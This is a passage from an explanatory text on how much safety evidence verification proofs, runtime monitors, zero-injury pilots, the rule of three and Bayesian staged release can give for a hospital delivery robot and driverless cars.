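The researchers also found that the simulator did not match its own written specification. The specification said that braking always slowed a moving car, but in the simulator's original settings, braking lowered the car's target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore speed up to 15 when it braked. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to that car, so the team trained a new network with different settings before verifying it.

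### Network sizes in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares the tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The table shows some of the problems described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Parameters are the weights and other numbers set during training.

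| Task of the network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds |
| Advice to aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule throughout a range of encounters |
| Classifying small photos (vision transformers) | About 70,000 | The answer for one photo stays the same if every colour value shifts by up to 1 part in 255 |
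| Recognising objects indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The answer stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| Classifying photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | The answer for one photo stays the same when some or all of its pixels change slightly |

The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some problems involved networks with 138 million parameters, far too large for the tools of 2017. But the problems for large networks cover only tiny input regions. A robot's camera moves by more than a hundredth of a millimetre whenever a wheel crosses a joint in the floor, which may be enough to take its input outside such a region. Proofs that cover every state of a system involve small networks with a handful of inputs.

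Training a network to withstand small changes makes proofs easier but can reduce accuracy. One such network correctly classified 84% of a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and the verifier could prove that 66% of the photos would stay correctly classified if every colour value shifted by up to 2 parts in 255. For a network trained to withstand shifts of 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Outside vision, *Veriphi* (2026) tested a logistics model with 106 million parameters and obtained proofs for four of ten sampled problems.

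Verification tools can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition's main track, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and gave none. A maker who relies on a tool's answer should therefore ask for a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

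### Why nobody can prove that a detector misses no one

The hospital wants a proof that the robot's detector never misses a person. The output property is simple, since the detector must report a person, but the input region would have to be every image that contains one. Even an image of 52 by 52 pixels is a list of 8,112 numbers. The robot needs a learned detector because nobody can write down which of these lists show a person, such as a patient half hidden by a curtain.

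Verifiers instead start with an image whose content they know and let its colour values vary slightly. The competition's object-detection problems use images of that size, and the property to prove is that the network still finds the same object after any small change to one given image. If a maker proved this for a thousand pictures of patients, it would know that faint noise cannot hide those patients in those pictures, but the proof would not cover a new patient.

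When a network takes pictures as input, using another network to generate them makes the input region easy to state. In another set of problems, a generator draws a vehicle on the road ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. The verification tool must prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly for every picture the generator can draw within a small range of those numbers. Someone must still validate the generator by checking whether real vehicles look like its pictures.

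A requirement about people also spans several parts of the machine. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of stopping at least ten feet from any pedestrian the machine sees. The machine has to perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop and carry out the decision. Engineers may be able to verify each step separately, but combining the results into a claim about the whole machine is hard. For example, a proof about the planner takes the pedestrian's position as given, but the detector only estimates it.

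### Monitors and fallbacks

If the maker cannot prove that the learned planner is safe, it can add a simpler program that overrides it. The planner proposes a movement ten times a second. A short hand-written monitor calculates whether the robot, after making that movement, could still stop 50 centimetres from every detected person. If it could not, the monitor rejects the proposal and a fallback controller brakes. Engineers can read the monitor and the fallback controller line by line and prove that together they enforce the 50-centimetre limit, so they don't need to verify the planner against this requirement.

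Prebet and colleagues derive such a monitor from their proof of the following rule. They also describe a less abrupt variant, in which the network ranks its possible actions and the software takes the highest-ranked one that passes the check.

The fallback needs its own justification. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor may detect weakened brakes but cannot by itself determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to easier conditions. Braking is a sensible default for a slow robot in a corridor, unless stopping would block a resuscitation team, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. A fallback can also cause harm, as when the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over after the collision.

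The proof about the monitor covers only people the robot detects. If the monitor gets its information from the same camera software as the planner, it will miss the same patients. The maker could give the monitor a separate laser scanner. If the camera and the scanner each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss one person in a million. But a patient lying on the floor under a dark blanket may be hard for both to detect. If the camera misses half the people the scanner misses, both will miss one person in 2,000, which is 500 times as many.

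Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on combining sensors in this way when they argue that about 100,000 hours of driving data could replace the billion hours they think direct statistical evidence would require. This reduction depends on the sensors rarely failing together, which the maker must measure by testing both sensors on the same people in the same conditions. A few hundred encounters without a joint miss would be far too few to support a claimed joint miss rate of one in a million.

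The safety evidence should include the monitor's rate of false alarms as well as its rate of misses. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year and checks ten times a second makes 144 million checks. If one check in a million wrongly finds a person too close, the robot will stop needlessly 144 times a year, and the planned fleet of 500 will do so 72,000 times. Staff may then ask the maker to make the monitor less sensitive. Uber added its one-second delay before emergency braking because of false alarms.

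### What a proof lets a maker claim

With the RSS proof, a maker can claim that its car will never hit the car in front on a single lane if it starts with a safe gap and all of these conditions hold:

- The front car never reverses or brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared.
- The rear car can always brake at 4 or more, and accelerates at no more than 2 while it responds.
- Its software responds within half a second, follows the rule and receives correct distances and speeds.

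A proof about a vehicle's learned controller can cover every combination of speeds and trips of any length, which no number of test drives could do. But the proof depends on assumptions about the brakes and sensors, and it doesn't give the probability that those assumptions hold. The maker has to measure how the brakes perform under load and how large the sensor errors are, and record the assumed values with the proven claim so that someone notices when a heavier load makes those values wrong.

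Validation must also establish whether the proved requirement is the right one. RSS is designed only to ensure that a car never causes an accident, because no car can prevent others from driving into it. A delivery robot built on the same principle would stand still while an unsteady patient walked into it. The hospital may decide that the robot should also chime or back away, which would be a new requirement that the maker would have to verify separately.

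## How much does a pilot without failures show?

The hospital pilot recorded no injuries in 4,800 robot-hours. Dividing injuries by hours gives a rate of zero, which isn't believable. The usual margin of error for a count of x failures is about ±1.96 × √x, which is also zero when there are no failures. By this method, a robot would look perfectly safe after a ten-minute pilot without injuries. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article for emergency doctors, warns that common approximations of this kind do not work when a study records no harm.

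It is more useful to ask how dangerous the robot could be and still have a fair chance of completing the pilot without injuring anyone.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trip has the same probability p of ending in an injury, and the outcome of one trip has no effect on the next. One trip is then injury-free with probability 1 − p, and n trips in a row are injury-free with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, the chance that 100 trips in a row are injury-free is about 37%.

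When exposure is measured in hours, let λ be the average number of injuries per hour, and divide each hour into K short steps. The probability of an injury in each step is λ/K, so the probability of no injuries in t hours is (1 − λ/K)^(Kt). As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The confidence bound is the highest rate that the record does not rule out at a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

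e^(−λt) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ t = 2.996 ÷ t ≈ 3 ÷ t

Under the rule of three, the failure rate after a period without failures may still be as high as 3 divided by the exposure. For n trips, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value of p close to 3 ÷ n, and the approximation is good even when n is small. For 20 trips it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

The rule became popular through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it in 1983 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 note by Louis and retell one of the 1983 examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had a serious reaction.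 The upper bound on its risk is 3 ÷ 167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the risk of the old agent. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove an appendix or gallbladder. None of the series included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the bounds on the risk of one ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such series.

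### The bound for the delivery robot

For the delivery robot, 3 ÷ 4,800 is 1 injury per 1,600 hours. The planned fleet would work 2 million hours a year, so the pilot does not rule out 1,250 injuries a year. The following table shows the probability that robots of different quality would complete the pilot without an injury.

| True injury rate | Chance of a clean pilot | Injuries per year in the planned fleet |
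|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.8% | 2,000 |
| 1 per 1,600 hours | 5% | 1,250 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 62% | 200 |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 95% | 20 |
| 1 per million hours | 99.5% | 2 |

The robot in the top row would very probably fail the pilot. The pilot can hardly distinguish between the robots in the last two rows, although one would injure ten times as many people as the other. The robot in the middle row would probably pass, but the fleet would then injure someone every other day.

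To show that the rate is below 1 per million hours, the maker would need 3 million hours without an injury. Ten robots working 8 hours a day would take 103 years to reach that total. The full fleet would take 18 months, but it would expose the public to the risk the maker was trying to measure. If the true rate were 1 per 10,000 hours, about 300 injuries would occur in those 18 months.

### What 95% confidence means

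The 95% describes how the method performs over many pilots. If a robot's true failure rate is 1 per 1,600 hours or higher, at most 5% of pilots of this length will have no failures. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular robot's rate is lower than that, though specialists sometimes treat the two as the same. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), for example, explains 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim about the software is true.

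Suppose makers develop 1,000 robot designs, of which 980 injure someone every 1,500 hours on average and 20 never injure anyone. Each design goes through a pilot of 4,800 hours. About 4% of the bad designs, or 40, complete the pilot without an injury by luck, as do all 20 good ones. Two-thirds of the designs with no recorded injuries are therefore worse than the bound, even though everyone calculated it correctly. To get the probability that a given robot is safe, an assessor must also consider how likely it was to be safe before the pilot, as Bayesian methods do.

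The bound is the highest rate compatible with the record, not an estimate of the actual rate. A rate of zero is just as compatible, and treating the bound as the likely rate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler and colleagues took up the problem after the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives, so by the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. She did have the disorder, but using that supposedly cautious figure would have put the chance of it at only 1.8%. Using 1 in 14,000, an estimate that also drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test, raised the chance to 5.3%.

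A hospital could make a similar mistake by comparing the robot's bound with the measured injury rate of human porters. This would compare the worst case for the robot with the average for the porters, the kind of incoherence that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against. Adding bounds together also exaggerates the risk. If the maker calculated separate bounds for collisions, trapped fingers and falls and added them, it would get 9 ÷ 4,800. But the same record contains no injuries of any of the three kinds, so the bound for the total is still 3 ÷ 4,800.

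### How many miles a driverless car would need

The best-known use of this calculation concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, took the human record on US roads as their benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the confidence C after n miles without one is:

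C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Reaching 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A car passes this test only if those 275 million miles are free of deaths. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would be involved in three deaths on average over that distance, and would pass only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car would have to be about 13 times as safe as a human driver.

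Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%, allowing for deaths during the test. A count of x deaths has a margin of error of about 1.96 × √x, so the margin is 20% of the count when x is about 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet of a hundred would take 400 years to drive. Rates of less severe failures would take less driving to measure.

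| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

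The last row assumes that the car is 20% better and that the tester wants an 80% chance of showing it. All the figures are for 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock point out that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% when it tests components. At that level, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 0.69, and the same hours of the delivery robot's pilot would support a rate of 1 injury per 6,900 hours instead of 1 per 1,600. A maker who quotes a bound should therefore also state its confidence level.

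Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the study's figure of 400 years silly, because nothing limits a company to a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and companies that run driverless taxis do accumulate miles by enlarging their fleets. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads would be a product launch, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what test-driving could prove before launch. Strigini (2025), a researcher in software reliability, defends their conclusion in the same discussion. He grants that the calculation assumes neither the car nor its conditions change, which is normally wrong. He still finds it useful, because a claim that fails even under the most favourable assumptions is clearly too optimistic.

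### Aviation's one in a billion

Commercial aviation aims for much lower rates, around one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) analyzes an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

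Redundancy could shorten the tests, but only if failures are independent, as with the robot's camera and laser scanner. Butler and Finelli show how hard it is to establish independence by testing. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, so that independent failures would coincide only once in 10 billion hours. If the two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely include no joint failures, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

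A robot that can cause only minor injuries, such as bruised shins, does not need to meet aviation's safety target. But showing that it causes no more than 1 injury per million hours would still take 3 million hours without an injury, 625 times as long as a 4,800-hour pilot.

### When the real bound is higher

The calculation so far assumes an ideal pilot. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance partly because assessors had told them of developers who wanted to put the hours from an operating record into the formula without further analysis. They say the formula applies only if the failure rate stays constant, each outcome is independent of earlier ones, the developers have detected every failure, and future use has exactly the same mix of inputs as the record. Pilots of robots rarely meet any of these conditions fully, and most departures from them make the true bound higher than 3 ÷ t.

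A robot that travels the same corridor forty times a day mostly repeats the same test. Suppose all ten robots worked in one hospital, and the danger comes from some feature of a building, such as a glass door that the sensors cannot detect. For estimating how common such features are, the 4,800 hours count as a sample of one hospital. Solving (1 − p)¹ = 0.05 gives p = 95%, so the pilot is compatible with a dangerous feature in 95% of hospitals. The same total hours spread across ten hospitals without an injury would lower that figure to 26%.

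Failures can also come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that leads a driverless car to make several mistakes in a row. They found that assuming test outcomes are independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes much too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than a clean one. This is probably because isolated failures among many successes are evidence that outcomes are not linked, whereas a clean record could be a lucky run of linked successes.

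**A milder setting.** Hospitals tend to start a pilot where trouble is least likely. Suppose the robots spent 5% of their pilot hours on wards for elderly patients, and that all the risk of injury is on those wards. Only 240 of the 4,800 hours then count, and the upper bound on the injury rate there is 1 per 80 hours. If the fleet will spend a quarter of its time on such wards, the pilot is consistent with up to 6,250 injuries a year instead of 1,250.

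Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in future use be identical to the mix in the record, not just similar. They describe software that a rare combination of inputs switches into a maintenance mode, in which it routinely fails at its normal job. An operating record would usually leave the mode out as irrelevant, but a new user's data might occasionally contain the combination. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS, but the software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. No amount of failure-free operation in places without jammers would have revealed this. Taken literally, the demand for an identical mix would rule out every pilot, since no two months in a hospital are the same. A maker can correct for a difference, such as the share of time on elderly wards, by calculating the bound separately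 for each setting, but only if it knows about the difference.

Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always test driverless cars with a trained operator ready to take over. If a staff member walks behind each delivery robot with a stop button, the pilot's record is evidence about the robot and the staff member together. If the staff member prevents nine out of ten injuries, the robot alone could injure someone every 160 hours. Developers of driverless cars therefore analyse each takeover to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. A hospital can do the same each time someone presses the stop button, but the result is a prediction, and a careless analyst may wrongly decide that the robot would have stopped anyway.

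**Missed failures.** If staff notice only half the injuries, a robot with injury rate λ has probability e^(−λt/2) of producing a clean record. The bound doubles to 6 ÷ t, which is 1 injury per 800 hours, or 2,500 a year in the fleet. Missing half is quite plausible in a hospital, where a confused patient may not report a knock and a nurse who finds the bruise the next morning may blame a fall. Road statistics are also incomplete. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, so a company that logs every scrape by its own cars cannot fairly compare that log with police records of human drivers' crashes.

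Sometimes staff notice an event but can't tell whether it was a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence under every possible reading of the record and keeping the lowest result when there are similar doubts about a driverless car. So the maker should count an injury if the robot bumped into a visitor who left before anyone could ask about a bruise.

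Developers improve their software during a pilot, which is one reason to run one. But if the maker installs a new version on day 45, the version it plans to sell has run for only the last 15 days, or 1,200 hours. Those hours alone give an upper bound of 1 injury per 400 hours. The maker may argue, perhaps correctly, that the new version is no worse than the old one, but 1,200 hours is too short a time to establish that.

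Some engineers have tried to predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as they fix it. Butler and Finelli tested this idea on experimental data for one program, whose probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet their requirement for a ten-hour flight after 23 repairs. But testers can repair only the faults they find, and finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years.

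A clean record can mislead if the maker chooses when to stop the pilot or whether to publish the result. A robot that injures someone every 1,600 hours on average has only a 5% chance of completing a planned 4,800-hour pilot without an injury. But if the maker restarts the count after each injury and stops at the first clean stretch of 4,800 hours, the robot will eventually get a clean record, on average after about 30,500 hours and 19 injuries. Selection can also happen without bad intent. If ten makers each test an equally dangerous robot once, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a clean record, and makers whose robots injured someone are unlikely to publicise their results. Medicine has long had this problem, and BMJ's blog on evidence-based medicine links to evidence that researchers report side effects selectively. To prevent this, makers can fix the length of the pilot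 and the definition of a failure in advance, and commit to publishing the result whatever it is.

### After one injury

If the robot does injure someone during the pilot, the maker can still calculate a bound. The probability of at most one injury in t hours is the probability of none, e^(−λt), plus the probability of exactly one, λt·e^(−λt). Setting the sum to 5% gives:

e^(−λt) × (1 + λt) = 0.05, so λ = 4.74 ÷ t

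With one injury in 4,800 hours, the bound rises from 1 per 1,600 hours to about 1 per 1,000, and the number of injuries a year that the pilot can't rule out rises from 1,250 to nearly 2,000. The robots would have to work another 2,800 hours without an injury to bring the bound back to 1 per 1,600. A second injury in the original 4,800 hours would raise the upper bound on the expected number of injuries in that time from 4.74 to 6.30.

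This assumes that the software stays the same. In practice the maker will want to correct whatever caused the injury, and should. But the maker cannot then delete the injury from the record and keep the 4,800 hours, because the corrected robot has not worked those hours.

A maker can also plan from the start to allow for a failure. Suppose its robot's true injury rate is one per 10 million hours, and the maker wants to show that the rate is below one per million. If it plans 3 million hours and allows no injuries, it has a 74% chance of success. If it plans 4.74 million hours and allows one, it has a 92% chance. The longer plan costs more, but it is less likely to fail a robot that meets the target because of one chance injury, and it gives the maker less reason to argue that an injury did not count.

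### What a pilot is good for

Medical researchers have a narrower idea of a pilot than most robot companies do. According to *Pilot Studies*, guidance from NCCIH, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, researchers should use a pilot to find out whether a study is feasible, such as whether patients will enrol, turn up and follow the treatment. The guidance lists assessing safety among the most common misuses of pilots, because a small study can reveal only extreme problems, such as a death or repeated serious harm. A pilot in which nothing goes wrong therefore doesn't show that the treatment is safe.

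The hospital can answer many such practical questions from the delivery robot's pilot. Any problem that occurs more often than once in 1,600 hours has at least a 95% chance of appearing during the pilot. If robots get stuck in lift doors once every 50 hours, the pilot will include about 96 cases, enough to measure the rate to within 20% and identify which lifts cause the problem. NCCIH advises researchers to set numerical targets for such measures beforehand. For example, the hospital could set a target that nurses have to free a robot no more than once in 200 trips.

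A pilot also lets the team check the assumptions behind its other evidence. The team can measure the robot's stopping distance on wet floors or its reaction time under load even if nobody is injured, and a few dozen hours may be enough to show that a figure in the design calculation was wrong.

Pilots are also much better at refuting a safety claim than at supporting one. If the maker claims 1 injury per million hours and is right, the chance of any injury during the pilot is only 0.5%, so a single injury would be strong evidence against the claim. A pilot without injuries does little to support it, because a robot a hundred times as dangerous would also injure no one 62% of the time.

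## Can prior confidence and staged release make up for a short record?

The rule of three uses only the robot's 4,800-hour record, but the maker already knew a good deal about the robot before the pilot began. It had calculated stopping distances, tested the brakes and perhaps proved that a monitor enforces the 50-centimetre limit. Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine such knowledge with an operating record. It starts from prior confidence, the probability that an assessor gives a safety claim before considering the record.

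In the earlier example of 1,000 designs, every good one completes the pilot without an injury, but only 4% of the bad ones do, so a clean pilot is about 25 times as likely from a good design. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the claim by that ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the record if the claim is true ÷ chance of the record if it is false)

With 20 good designs in 1,000, a clean pilot raises the odds that a design is good from 1:49 to 1:2, which is why two-thirds of the designs with clean records were bad. If 900 in 1,000 are good, the odds rise from 9:1 to about 220:1, a probability of 99.5%. A clean pilot is weaker evidence when the bad designs are less dangerous. If they injured someone every 50,000 hours instead of every 1,500, 91% of them would complete the pilot without an injury, and a clean record would raise a prior confidence of 90% to just under 91%.

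### Starting from ignorance

An assessor who knows nothing beforehand could treat every failure rate as equally plausible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what such an assessor may conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. The record makes high rates less plausible, reducing the weight of each rate λ in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours, e^(−λt), over those weights gives:

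chance of t more hours without a failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one-half. The delivery robot's injury-free pilot therefore gives even odds of another 4,800 operating hours without an injury, which the planned fleet would accumulate in 21 hours. The fleet's chance of getting through its first year without one is about 1 in 400. The same weights put 95% of the probability below a rate of 3 ÷ t₀, which matches the rule of three. Bayesian updating by itself therefore gains nothing, and any improvement has to come from what the assessor knew beforehand.

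For very demanding targets, almost all of the assessor's confidence must come from what they knew before testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without a failure but can test for only a thousand hours. That person essentially has to believe the system can meet the target before the test starts.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for grounds for such beliefs and found them weak. One is the maker's history. If all n of a maker's earlier products met their safety target, and the assessor knew nothing else about the maker's methods, the next one has a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of doing so. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, assuming the new product is like the old ones. Another ground is improvement during testing. In data from a command and control system, the mean time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure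 and the 130th, but reaching the 130th took almost 12 times as much running time as reaching the 40th. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though they expected no dramatic improvement.

### Stating only what the assessor can defend

A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution, which gives a probability for every range of possible failure rates. No test report contains one, so assessors often choose a convenient mathematical curve. Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, says this asks engineers to "pretend they know more than they do". The shape of the curve matters little when there are many failures to count, but it can largely determine the answer when there are none.

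In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this figure", instead of choosing a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the calculation uses the one that gives the safety claim the lowest probability after accounting for the record.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this to the RAND benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The claim is that a driverless car is at least as safe as human drivers on average. Its developers aimed for a car a hundred times as safe, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. The worst distribution consistent with that confidence puts 90% of the probability exactly at the developers' goal and 10% just above the human rate. The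 10% falls there because a much more dangerous car would soon cause a death, while a car only slightly worse than a human driver could keep a clean record for longer.

Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which requires a record 2.11 times as likely from the good car as from the bad one. A record of 69 million miles without a death is enough, because the good car has a 99% chance of producing it and the bad car 47%. RAND's method needed 275 million miles. But with a prior confidence of only 10%, the conservative method needs 476 million. The two methods need the same number of miles when prior confidence is close to 50%, so an assessor who thinks the developers probably missed their goal would need fewer miles with RAND's method, which ignores the prior.

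This method never supports a claim stronger than the developers' goal, however many miles the cars drive, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better. The result is also conservative only for the claim it was calculated for. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) call this conservatism "relative, not absolute", because each claim has its own worst-case distribution. An assessor who finds the worst-case distribution for a car's death rate cannot reuse it to predict whether the fleet will get through next year without a death.

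The saving of 206 million miles depends on the 90% prior confidence, which is hard to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, reaching 90% would require eight earlier cars that had all met the goal. Showing by the rule of three that just one of them had met it would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues look instead to simple monitors and fallbacks that contain no machine learning. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a follow-up paper by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), proposes a starting figure for the prior. It is the fraction of similar systems, similarly verified as free of safety faults, that long operation later showed to be free of them.

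Engineers should record how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, but they have been slow to do so. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that nobody kept this record. Individual cases show that careful work can fail badly. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of not starting properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Without better statistics, a prior confidence of 90% is mostly expert judgement.

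### Growing a fleet in steps

A maker can start selling a robot before proving an injury rate for the robot's whole life. It can assess whether the next few months are likely to pass without an injury, operate for that long, and then reassess with the longer record. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how much each step may rely on the previous one.

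Let P be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault, so that its design will never cause a mishap. With probability 1 − P it does have one, and nobody knows how often the fault will cause harm. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the record so far. If the next period is k times as long as the record, a faulty system gets through both with probability x^(1+k). Given a clean record, the probability that the next period will also be clean is then:

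[P + (1 − P)·x^(1+k)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)·x]

The assessor doesn't know x, so takes the value between 0 and 1 that makes the result smallest. Spreading the uncertainty over several failure rates cannot make the result worse than the single worst value does. For the delivery robot, suppose P is 0.9 and k is 5, so the next period is 24,000 hours.

| Injury rate if the robot has a fault | Chance of a clean pilot (x) | Chance that the pilot and the next 24,000 hours are both clean (x⁶) | Probability of a clean next period after a clean pilot |
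|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 3,000 hours | 20% | 0.006% | 97.8% |
| 1 per 6,900 hours | 50% | 1.6% | 94.9% |
| 1 per 13,000 hours | 69% | 11% | 94.0% |
| 1 per 46,000 hours | 90% | 53% | 96.3% |

A very dangerous fault would probably have shown up in the pilot, and a very mild one will probably stay hidden in the next period too. The worst case is a fault between these two, mild enough to go undetected in the pilot's 4,800 hours but serious enough to injure someone in the next 24,000. Even in that case, the probability of no injury in the next period is 94%.

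The ten pilot robots would take 300 days to work 24,000 hours, 50 robots on the planned schedule would take about six weeks, and all 500 robots would take just over four days. If no injury occurs, the record grows to 28,800 hours, which supports another 144,000 on the same terms. Two more such steps would bring the total to 6.2 million hours, or about three years of the full fleet's work.

### Why long forecasts rest on the prior

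A fleet that grows steadily uses up its covered hours faster than one that stays the same size. If a factory adds the same number of vehicles every month, the total exposure grows with the square of the time t since production began. The covered period h ends when the total reaches k + 1 times the present record:

(t + h)² = (k + 1)·t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)·t

For k = 5, a year of clean operation covers the next 1.45 years if the fleet grows at a constant production rate, whatever that rate is, compared with five years if the fleet stays the same size. A sudden expansion shortens the cover further. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a vehicle for a restricted site such as a mine, with five vehicles on trial for two years and then ten new ones every month. At the end of the trial, the five vehicles alone would be covered for ten years, but the cover drops to ten months once production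 starts. Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps it from falling below about 15 months.

The next table gives the prior confidence needed for a given confidence in the next period.

| Length of the next period | For 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/25 of the record | 0.9% | 7.1% | 53% |
| 1/5 of the record | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| As long as the record | 67% | 82% | 96% |
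| 5 times the record | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times the record | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the top row, confidence comes mostly from the record. An assessor who gives the robot less than a 1% chance of being free of faults may still be 90% confident that it will cause no harm in the 192 hours after the pilot. The record adds almost nothing in the bottom row, because nearly any fault will cause harm over a long enough future. The chance of avoiding harm is then hardly better than the chance that there is no fault. The fleet's first year would be more than 400 times as long as the pilot, which puts it beyond the bottom row.

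A faulty robot is still unsafe when it is released in steps, but the steps give the maker time to react before many people are hurt. Each of the four steps above carries a risk of at most 6%, and together they carry a risk of injury of up to 10%, which is the doubt the maker started with. Suppose the robot has the worst fault in the first table, and the maker needs two weeks after the first injury to investigate and halt the fleet. In those two weeks, about six more people would be hurt if 500 robots were at work, compared with an expected 0.6 if 50 were.

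### Where the calculation stops applying

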